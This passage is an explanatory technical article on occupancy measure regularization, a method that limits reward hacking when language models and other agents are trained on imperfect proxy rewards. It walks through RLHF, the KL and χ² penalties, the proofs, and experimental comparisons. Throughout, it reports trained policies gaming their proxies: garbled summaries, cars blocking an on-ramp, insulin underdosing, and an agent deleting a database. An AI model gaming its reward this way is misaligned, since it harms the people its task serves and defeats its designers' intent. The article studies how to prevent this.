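# Occupancy measure regularization for large language models

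## Fine-tuning against a reference model, and what an occupancy measure is

Occupancy measure regularization trains an AI system on a reward that its designers know is imperfect, and penalizes the system more the further its behaviour moves from that of an older, trusted system. The penalty compares the two systems' occupancy measures, meaning the share of time each spends in each situation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed this method as a guard against reward hacking, in which a system scores higher on its training reward but does worse at what its designers wanted. Developers already train language models with a related penalty, which compares the probabilities of the models' outputs.

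### How RLHF trains a language model

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Pretraining on internet text teaches the model to continue documents rather than to answer questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main methods for turning it into a model that answers them. Its standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and has three stages.

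It starts with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

Then comes the reward model. For some 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking splits into pairs of a better and a worse answer. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. For a pair in which the labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the training loss is

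$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The value of $\sigma$ is the estimated probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$. A score difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

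The last stage is reinforcement learning. A copy of the supervised model generates responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the copy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This stage uses no human labels. Labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model trained this way to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

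### Why the score is only a proxy

This procedure never uses the true reward, which is what the designer cares about. It uses the reward model's score as a proxy reward. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Their paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, says the proxy is imperfect because a reward model has limited capacity and learns from a small number of comparisons over a narrow range of texts. The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

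Some of the errors are systematic. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made a summary shorter, human judges preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists writing style, above all length, as what policies most commonly exploit. According to the survey, this is because a single number captures "longer answers tend to be better" more easily than it captures conciseness.

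In a recent case, OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, put more and more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them.

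Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against one reward model with progressively weaker restraints, and had labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but beyond a certain point the labelers liked them less while their predicted quality stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. One of these over-trained models summarized a post about wanting to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". It used much the same misspelt phrases for posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent.

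Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as what occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted reference policy. In that case, the designer would have done better to skip the reinforcement learning.

### The KL-penalized objective

The usual defence is to hold the model close to a reference model, normally the supervised fine-tuned one. Training then maximizes

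$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

Here $D$ is the collection of prompts, $x$ a prompt drawn from it and $y$ a response that the model in training writes. $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that this model gives to the whole response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to the same response. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts and responses, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ is a coefficient that the developer sets. (InstructGPT's full objective adds a term for ordinary pretraining text, which plays no part here.)

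The logarithmic term subtracts $\beta\ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, points of reward from a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model. Since the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, this penalty can also be written as a sum over tokens. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, write the objective both for the whole response and token by token.

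With $\beta = 0$ the model optimizes the proxy with no penalty for leaving the reference, and with a very large $\beta$ it stays a copy of the reference. Early practice had no theory for choosing a value in between. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) chose the coefficient "in an ad-hoc way" and used 0.02 for most runs. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the model's outputs varied and similar to the texts the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. Most RLHF implementations still use a penalty of this kind, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

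### States, policies and occupancy measures

In reinforcement learning, a state $s$ is the situation at a given step, and an action $a$ is what the system does there. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. Every action earns a reward $R(s,a)$ and leads to a next state, possibly with some randomness. For language models, Yuan and colleagues take the state to be the prompt plus all tokens so far, and the action to be the next token. Lambert describes standard RLHF more coarsely, with the prompt as the state and the complete response as a single action.

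A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$. As Laidlaw and colleagues define it, the return of a policy adds up the expected rewards of all steps with these weights:

$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to one, so the return is a weighted average of the reward per step. The occupancy measure has the same form, with a probability in place of the expected reward:

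$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{Pr}_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Here $\mathrm{Pr}_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The values of $\mu_\pi$ sum to one over all state-action pairs, so $\mu_\pi$ is a probability distribution. It gives the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each pair.

The return is the expected reward under this distribution. To see it, write the expected reward at step $t$ as a sum over all pairs, each reward weighted by the probability of its pair: $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(s_t,a_t)]=\sum_{s,a}\mathrm{Pr}_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)\,R(s,a)$. Put this into the formula for the return and move the sum over pairs to the front. What multiplies each $R(s,a)$ is then the definition of $\mu_\pi(s,a)$:

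$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward function on those states and actions, including the true reward, which nobody has written down. This makes the occupancy measure a natural quantity to constrain when the specified reward may be wrong. It also determines the policy in every state the policy reaches, because dividing $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ by its sum over actions in state $s$ gives $\pi(a\mid s)$. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates this textbook result.

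Language models need an adjusted definition because RLHF usually applies no discount ($\gamma=1$), which would make the factor $1-\gamma$ zero. Since responses are finite, Yuan and colleagues define the occupancy of a state as the probability that a response passes through it. Total expected reward is again the sum of occupancy times reward.

### A machine with two states

Suppose a machine is either working or broken, and it starts out working. At each step, the operator either maintains it, which keeps it working, or skips maintenance, and it is broken at the next step. A broken machine stays broken, and the operator can only wait. The policy skips maintenance with probability 0.1, and $\gamma=0.9$.

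Discounted visits to a state have two sources, as *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains: the process starts there, or it flows in from an earlier step. Call the occupancy of the working state $m$. The start contributes $1-\gamma=0.1$. The flow contributes $\gamma$ times the 0.9 probability of maintenance times $m$. So

$$m = 0.1 + 0.9\times 0.9\times m, \qquad m=\frac{0.1}{0.19}\approx 0.526,$$

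and the broken state takes the remaining 0.474. The same sum for a more careful reference policy, which skips maintenance with probability 0.01, gives $m = 0.1/0.109\approx 0.917$. With a reward of 1 for each step in the working state and 0 otherwise, the return is simply $m$.

| Occupancy of | Reference policy (skips 1%) | New policy (skips 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| working, maintain | 0.908 | 0.474 |
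| working, skip | 0.009 | 0.053 |
| broken, wait | 0.083 | 0.474 |
| **Return** | **0.917** | **0.526** |

The operator's habits changed by nine percentage points, and the machine's share of time out of order went from 8% to 47%.

### Two divergences and the proposal

A penalty needs a number for how far a new distribution $P$ lies from an old one $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under $P$, of the logarithm of their ratio. The χ² divergence is the average, under $P$, of the ratio itself, minus one:

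$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}, \qquad \chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\,\frac{P_i}{Q_i}-1.$$

The operator's choice in the working state is a biased coin, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 under the reference policy and 0.9 and 0.1 under the new one. For this pair,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.99}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.01}\approx 0.144, \qquad \chi^2 = 0.9\cdot\frac{0.9}{0.99}+0.1\cdot\frac{0.1}{0.01}-1\approx 0.818.$$

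Both divergences are zero when the coins are identical. Neither is a true distance, because swapping the coins changes them to 0.071 and 0.090. If the new policy skipped maintenance half the time, the KL divergence would rise to 1.6 and the χ² divergence to 24, because KL's logarithm dampens large ratios. Huang, Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2024) had already argued for χ² over KL in training on preference data in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

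The KL penalty of RLHF is an action-distribution penalty. It compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state and averages the result over the states that the new policy visits. For the machine, this comes to $0.526\times 0.144\approx 0.076$. The broken state adds nothing because only one action is possible there. The KL divergence between the two occupancy columns in the table is 0.611, about eight times as large.

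A larger coefficient would not make up the difference, because the action-distribution penalty can be higher when skipping maintenance is harmless than when it is ruinous. Suppose the machine repairs itself after one step, so that skipping maintenance hardly matters. The occupancy divergence then falls from 0.611 to 0.245, as it should. But the action-distribution penalty rises from 0.076 to 0.133, because the policy now spends more time in the one state where its action probabilities differ from the reference's.

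Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose to penalize the distance between occupancy measures instead of the distance between action probabilities. With $\tilde R$ for the proxy reward and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, training maximizes

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2\big(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big)}.$$

They chose this form because it follows from a lower bound they proved on the true reward. However, the two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot's single response when that response is treated as one action.

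## What an occupancy penalty guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues first proposed occupancy regularization in a 2023 workshop paper, *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*. The 2025 version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR as *Correlated Proxies*, rests on a theorem about proxies that correlate with the true reward. The theorem gives a lower bound on a trained policy's true reward. The bound depends on the policy's gain in proxy reward, the χ² divergence between the two occupancy measures, and the strength of the correlation. A designer can determine the first two but not the correlation, because it depends on the true reward.

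### What makes a reward a proxy

A definition of reward hacking has to distinguish a flawed proxy for the goal from a reward that was never a proxy for it. Training a system on the negative of the true reward will lower the true reward, but that is not reward hacking. The definition also needs a threshold, since a policy can get mediocre results without hacking its reward. An earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues counted a proxy as safe only if it was a rescaled copy of the true reward, which real proxies are not.

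Laidlaw and colleagues use the reference policy for both purposes. They argue that designers choose a proxy with some ordinary range of behaviour in mind. In one of their simulations, learned controllers drive some of the cars merging onto a highway. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. This proxy makes sense with human drivers because faster traffic shortens commutes.

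To state this exactly, put both rewards in standard units:

$$Z=\frac{R-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R},\qquad \tilde Z=\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}.$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, $\tilde R$ is the proxy, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are their standard deviations over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. $Z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a pair's true reward exceeds the reference policy's average, and $\tilde Z$ is the same quantity for the proxy. The proxy is *r-correlated* if the average of $Z\tilde Z$ under the reference policy's occupancy measure equals $r$, where $r > 0$.

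This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which ignores a reward's scale and zero point. That suits reward models, whose zero point is arbitrary. The definition does not limit how far the two rewards can differ on pairs that the reference never visits.

A proxy is *hackable* if some policy that is optimal for it has a lower true return than the reference policy, the same threshold as before. Average speed is hackable in this sense. The trained cars stop on the on-ramp, which lets traffic on the highway flow freely, but the drivers stuck behind them never arrive.

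Learned rewards can also meet the definition. If a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference's behaviour is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then the correlation $r$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$. For example, an error of 40% of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.6. RLHF reward models minimize a loss on comparisons instead of a squared error, so this result is only suggestive for them.

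### The theorem and its proof

Let $G$ be the average of $Z$ under a new policy's occupancy measure, and $g$ the average of $\tilde Z$. These are the policy's gains over the reference in true and proxy reward, each in standard deviations. For every policy that visits only pairs the reference also visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G\;\ge\;\frac{g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r},$$

where χ² is the divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from the reference's. The square root is a charge that grows with the distance between the two.

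The proof follows the error $e=\tilde Z-rZ$, which is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Under the reference, $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ both have mean zero and variance one, so $e$ has mean zero as well. Its variance is

$$1+r^2-2r\cdot r=1-r^2.$$

The question is how large the average of $e$ can become under the new policy. Since its average under the reference is zero, subtracting that average changes nothing:

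$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi\, e=\sum_{s,a}(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})\,e=\sum_{s,a}\left(\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}}\;e\right)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}}}\right).$$

The last step multiplies and divides by the same square root, which turns the sum into a product of two lists of numbers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a sum is at most the square root of the first list's sum of squares times the second's:

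$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi\, e\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,e^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})^2}{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}}}.$$

The sum under the first root is the variance of $e$, which is $1-r^2$. The sum under the second root is the χ² divergence. Expanding the square gives the terms $\mu_\pi^2/\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-2\mu_\pi+\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$, which add up to $\sum\mu_\pi^2/\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1$ because both occupancy measures sum to one.

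So the average of $e$ under the new policy, which is $g-rG$, is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Solving for $G$ gives the theorem.

The training objective follows directly. Multiply the right side by $r\sigma_{\tilde R}$, a positive constant, and drop the reference's proxy return, which does not depend on $\pi$. What remains is the penalized objective from the end of the previous section, now with a value for its coefficient:

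$$\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

A perfect proxy ($r=1$) needs no penalty. The coefficient is $0.44\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$ at $r=0.9$ and $0.8\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$ at $r=0.6$, and it never exceeds $\sigma_{\tilde R}$.

A policy that maximizes this objective exactly cannot be reward hacking. The reference policy has zero penalty, so the maximizer must score at least as well on the objective as the reference. Its gain in proxy reward is then at least as large as the penalty term in the theorem, so its true reward is no lower than the reference's. The guarantee still holds if $\lambda$ is larger than the formula requires, so $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is safe for any positive correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty on action distributions can give such a guarantee in general.

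### A worked example

Take a proxy with $r=0.6$. A trained policy raises the proxy reward by 0.45 standard deviations, and the χ² divergence between the occupancy measures is 0.25. The charge is $\sqrt{0.64\times 0.25}=0.4$, so the true gain is at least

$$\frac{0.45-0.4}{0.6}\approx 0.083$$

standard deviations. With a proxy gain of only 0.3, the bound would be $-0.17$ and would no longer exclude a loss.

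Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to $\tilde Z$ instead of $e$ shows that the proxy gain cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which is 0.5. Only a gain between 0.4 and 0.5 therefore gives a guarantee. To reach that range, the policy has to use nearly all of its departure from the reference to raise the proxy.

A weaker proxy lowers the guaranteed true gain despite the factor $1/r$, because the subtracted penalty grows as $r$ falls. With the same gain of 0.45 and the same χ², the guaranteed true gain drops to 0.034 at $r=0.5$, and at $r=0.4$ a loss of up to 0.02 is possible.

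The proxy gain that the theorem requires to rule out a loss grows quickly with larger changes in behaviour. For the careless machine operator of the previous section, χ² is 2.27, so at $r=0.6$ the proxy would have to rise by 1.2 standard deviations.

### A sharper bound from the worst case

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, ICLR 2026) obtains a guarantee more directly. It considers every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The true reward is in this set, so the policy does at least as well under the true reward as it does in the worst case.

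This is a max-min problem, with the policy maximizing and an imagined adversary choosing the reward. Such problems usually require training both sides in turn. Here the adversary's best choice has a formula, which Liu and colleagues derive with Lagrange multipliers. With $g$ again for the proxy gain, the worst-case true gain is

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})-g^2}.$$

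A shorter way to see this is to split the standardized true reward into two parts, $Z=r\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,W$, where $W$ has mean zero and variance one under the reference and is uncorrelated with the proxy. When the policy raises the proxy by $g$, the first part contributes $rg$, so only the $W$ part can lower the true reward. The policy's departure from the reference has total squared size $\chi^2$, of which $g^2$ is movement along the proxy and doesn't change the mean of $W$. The remaining $\chi^2-g^2$ limits how far the policy can lower that mean.

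On the numbers of the worked example, the formula gives

$$0.6\times 0.45-0.8\times\sqrt{0.25-0.2025}\approx 0.096,$$

compared with 0.083 from the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues. Their bound charges for the whole departure from the reference, including the part that went into raising the proxy.

The max-min bound guarantees a larger gain wherever the older bound already guarantees one, but it doesn't guarantee a gain for any additional policies, because both bounds cross zero at $g=\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, which is 0.4 in the example.

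### Where the guarantee runs out

Neither bound covers a policy that does something the reference never does. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward for such behavior, which could be arbitrarily bad. Language models normally give every token some probability, so in principle they avoid this problem. But if a policy often produces texts that the reference would almost never write, the ratio of new to old probability for those texts is enormous, and χ² is too large for any useful guarantee.

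The designer must also estimate $r$, because it is a correlation with the true reward, which the designer does not have. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining careful true-reward labels for a sample of the reference's behaviour and computing a confidence interval for the correlation. If 100 independent labels give an estimate of 0.6, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. A cautious designer would use the lower end, which would reduce the guaranteed gain in the worked example from 0.083 to about 0.01.

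The bound can be useless even when $r$ is known. Laidlaw and colleagues prove (Lemma A.3) that for every $r$ between 0 and 1, there are cases where some policy beats the reference on both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. Their construction for $r=0.5$ is small enough to check by hand. The system starts in state 1 two-thirds of the time and in state 2 otherwise, then takes one action, and its choice matters only in state 1.

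| | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference's share | Better policy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, action 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| State 1, action 2 | −1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0 | −1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Always choosing action 1 raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy by 0.41. But χ² is 2/3, so the penalty is 0.71 and the bound is $-0.60$. A smaller shift toward action 1 does not help, because the proxy gain and the penalty shrink in the same proportion. The penalized objective is highest at the reference policy, so training on it would change nothing.

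The max-min formula gives $-0.41$ for the same policy, and no higher guarantee is possible. Suppose the true rewards in the three rows were 0, 1 and −1 instead of 1, −1 and 0. Their correlation with the proxy would still be 0.5, but action 2 would be the right choice, and always taking action 1 would lose exactly 0.41 standard deviations. A designer who knows only the proxy and $r$ cannot tell these two situations apart, so the caution is justified unless the designer learns more about the true reward.

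Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for every $r$ there are cases where the bound rises above zero and where maximizing it leads to the best policy under the true reward. They could not give general conditions that identify these cases, and turned to experiments.

### Experiments outside language models

They used the traffic simulation and three other environments:

- In the pandemic simulation, a policy sets the level of lockdown restrictions, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
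- In the glucose simulation, a policy gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health risk and the proxy mainly the cost of the insulin.
- In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy pays extra when the robot stands in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.

The reference policies for the three simulations imitate a standard model of human driving, a mix of real and hand-written lockdown strategies, and a conventional insulin controller. For the gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward, then made it act at random 10% of the time to leave room for improvement.

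They trained policies on each proxy with no penalty and with six kinds of penalty, which used either the KL or the χ² divergence to compare action distributions, occupancy measures over state-action pairs, or occupancy measures over states alone. The theorem also holds for states alone if the rewards do not depend on the action. They ran each penalty at a range of coefficients with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward at the best coefficient for the main comparisons. Higher is better throughout.

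| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
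| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty hacked its proxy. The case for occupancy penalties is clearest in the glucose simulation, where the state-action penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried action penalties there at 21 coefficients, and every resulting policy scored below the reference. The proxy rewards saving insulin, so a policy learns to give slightly less each time. Each dose stays close to what the reference would have given, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range.

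Occupancy penalties had a smaller advantage elsewhere. In traffic, an action penalty recovered most of the possible gain, and the χ² penalty on states alone did worse than either action penalty. In the pandemic simulation, only occupancy penalties clearly improved on the reference policy, but they fell far short of training on the true reward. In the gridworld, policies trained with an occupancy χ² penalty outperformed the one trained on the true reward, so the true-reward results are not a strict upper bound.

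These results use the best coefficient, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified by looking at the true reward, something a designer cannot do. The theorem offers $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}$ as a setting that is safe for any positive correlation. In the full results, the state-action penalty at that strength did at least slightly better than the reference in traffic, the pandemic simulation and the gridworld. In the glucose simulation, it scored −113.3 thousand, well below the reference's −72.6 thousand. The theorem covers an exact maximizer of the exact objective. In practice, a learned estimate replaces the ratio of the occupancy measures, and reinforcement learning only approximates the maximum, so the protection can fail even at a coefficient that is safe in theory.

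### How the max-min method compares

Liu and colleagues compared their method in the same environments with ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), the algorithm Laidlaw and colleagues use to apply their penalty. They found that ORPO's original code trained its estimate of the occupancy ratio too little, so they also ran a version that trained the estimate for longer. The table shows true rewards. The reference scores differ from those in the previous table, so scores are comparable only within a row.

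| | Reference | ORPO | ORPO, longer-trained estimate | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | not run | 16.32 |

Neither the original ORPO nor max-min is clearly better on true reward. ORPO scored higher in traffic, in the gridworld and on the language model, but it fell below the reference in the pandemic simulation, while max-min did not. Most of that difference seems to come from the better estimate, since ORPO with longer training nearly matched max-min in the pandemic simulation.

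Max-min was designed for the worst case, and its worst-case scores were mostly much better than ORPO's. In traffic it scored −268 standard deviations, compared with −19,600 for ORPO. In the glucose simulation it scored −1.7, compared with −27.5 for ORPO. ORPO came out ahead only in the gridworld, where the version with the longer-trained estimate scored −1.09, compared with −1.37 for max-min.

But all of these scores are negative, so neither method produced a policy guaranteed to improve on the reference. By the max-min formula, a score of −268 in traffic corresponds to a χ² of about 80,000, compared with 0.25 in the worked example. Under the true reward, all the policies except the original ORPO's in the pandemic simulation did improve on the reference. The theorems do not explain these improvements, because the policies had moved much too far from the reference for either bound to be useful.

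One way to get a positive guarantee is to assume more about the true reward. Liu and colleagues also trained a version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, which leaves the adversary fewer options. When the adversary was limited to the proxy's features, the worst-case scores were positive, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation. But the true rewards in these tests included features that the proxies lacked, such as commute time and political cost. When the adversary could use those, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

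Max-min also needs a value for $r$, and its results depend heavily on the choice. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in each of the four environments outside language models. Only 13 of the 36 resulting policies beat the reference on true reward, and in traffic only two of nine did. Selecting $r$ by the worst-case score gave a policy that beat the reference in all four environments. This is an advantage over choosing a coefficient by true reward, because the worst-case score can be computed without knowing the true reward.

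The two papers report very different results for ORPO at the theorem's coefficient. In the gridworld with $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}=0.05$, Laidlaw and colleagues report a true reward of 7.99. Liu and colleagues ran ORPO at nearly the same setting and got 0.46, far below the reference.

The comparison used Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model. A reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. Max-min's worst-case score was −0.10, against −1.84 for ORPO. That score was the closest max-min came to a guarantee without assumptions about features. The test treated each response as a single action, so neither method had to estimate an occupancy ratio. Neither paper tested a language model over several turns, where its earlier actions would affect which states it reaches.

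## Choosing the state: when an occupancy penalty differs from a KL penalty

Suppose an agent has 100 steps to finish a task, and at each step it may slip into a state it cannot leave, for example by deleting the only copy of a database. Under the reference policy the chance of this is 0.1% per step, and training raises it to 1%. The KL divergence between the two action distributions is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999}\approx 0.014$$

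nats per step (a nat is the unit of a KL divergence computed with natural logarithms). A developer who watches this number would notice almost nothing. Yet the chance that the agent ends up in the bad state rises from $1-0.999^{100}=9.5\%$ to $1-0.99^{100}=63\%$. The KL divergence between the two policies' final states, slipped or not slipped, is 0.87 nats, some 60 times the figure for a single step.

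For a language model, the size of this gap depends on what the designer counts as a state and on whether the penalty sums or averages over the steps.

### Why averaged action penalties carry no guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general result about this kind of failure, their Theorem A.5. It covers every training objective of the form

$$L'(\pi)=J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)-g\Big((1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t D_f\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big).$$

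Here $D_f$ is an f-divergence, such as KL or χ², which is the average under the reference of some convex function $f$ of the probability ratio. The function $g$ can be any strictly increasing function with $g(0)=0$, such as multiplication by a positive coefficient of any size, or a square root. For every such $f$ and $g$, and every correlation $r$ between 0 and 1, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy scores higher than the reference on $L'$ but earns less true reward.

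The proof constructs an environment with four states. For $r=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it looks like this:

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference's share of time | New policy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (permanent) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 (permanent) | −1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 (can move to 4) | 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| 4 (permanent) | −1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.133 |

The proxy and true rewards agree in states 1 and 2, where the reference policy spends 80% of its time, and disagree in the other two. The only real choice is in state 3, where the reference policy moves to state 4 with probability 1% per step and the new policy does so with probability 2%. Doubling this probability raises the proxy return by 0.066 and lowers the true return by the same amount.

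The action penalty barely changes. In state 3 the KL divergence between the two policies is 0.0039, and the new policy spends 6.7% of its time there, so the average divergence is 0.00026. The penalty's coefficient would have to exceed 250 to outweigh the gain in proxy reward.

A designer could choose a coefficient that large, but it would be too small for a longer horizon. With $\gamma=0.999$, the construction uses probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2% per step. The proxy gain is still about 0.067, but the average KL is ten times smaller, so the coefficient would have to be about 2,600. The proof takes $g$ as given and then picks a discount factor close enough to 1 to make the penalty fail, so no $g$ chosen in advance works for every discount factor.

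The occupancy penalty of Theorem 5.1 rules out the new policy. The χ² divergence between the two columns of shares is 0.022 and the coefficient for $r=0.6$ is 0.8, so the penalty is $0.8\times\sqrt{0.022}\approx 0.12$, nearly twice the proxy gain.

### Single responses

In ordinary RLHF, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action, the policy has no influence over which state it is in, because prompts come from a dataset. If $\rho(x)$ is the probability of drawing prompt $x$, the occupancy ratio is

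$$\frac{\mu_\pi(x,y)}{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(x,y)}=\frac{\rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

An f-divergence depends on the two policies only through this ratio and the reference policy's probabilities. So for every f-divergence, the divergence between the occupancy measures equals the divergence between the response distributions, averaged over prompts (Laidlaw et al., Lemma A.6). A developer who trains a chatbot on single responses with a KL penalty is therefore already using an occupancy penalty, and can only change which divergence the penalty uses.

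### Token by token

Implementations usually compute the penalty one token at a time. The state is then a history state, made up of the prompt and all tokens so far, and no two token sequences lead to the same one. For this case, Lemma A.7 states that

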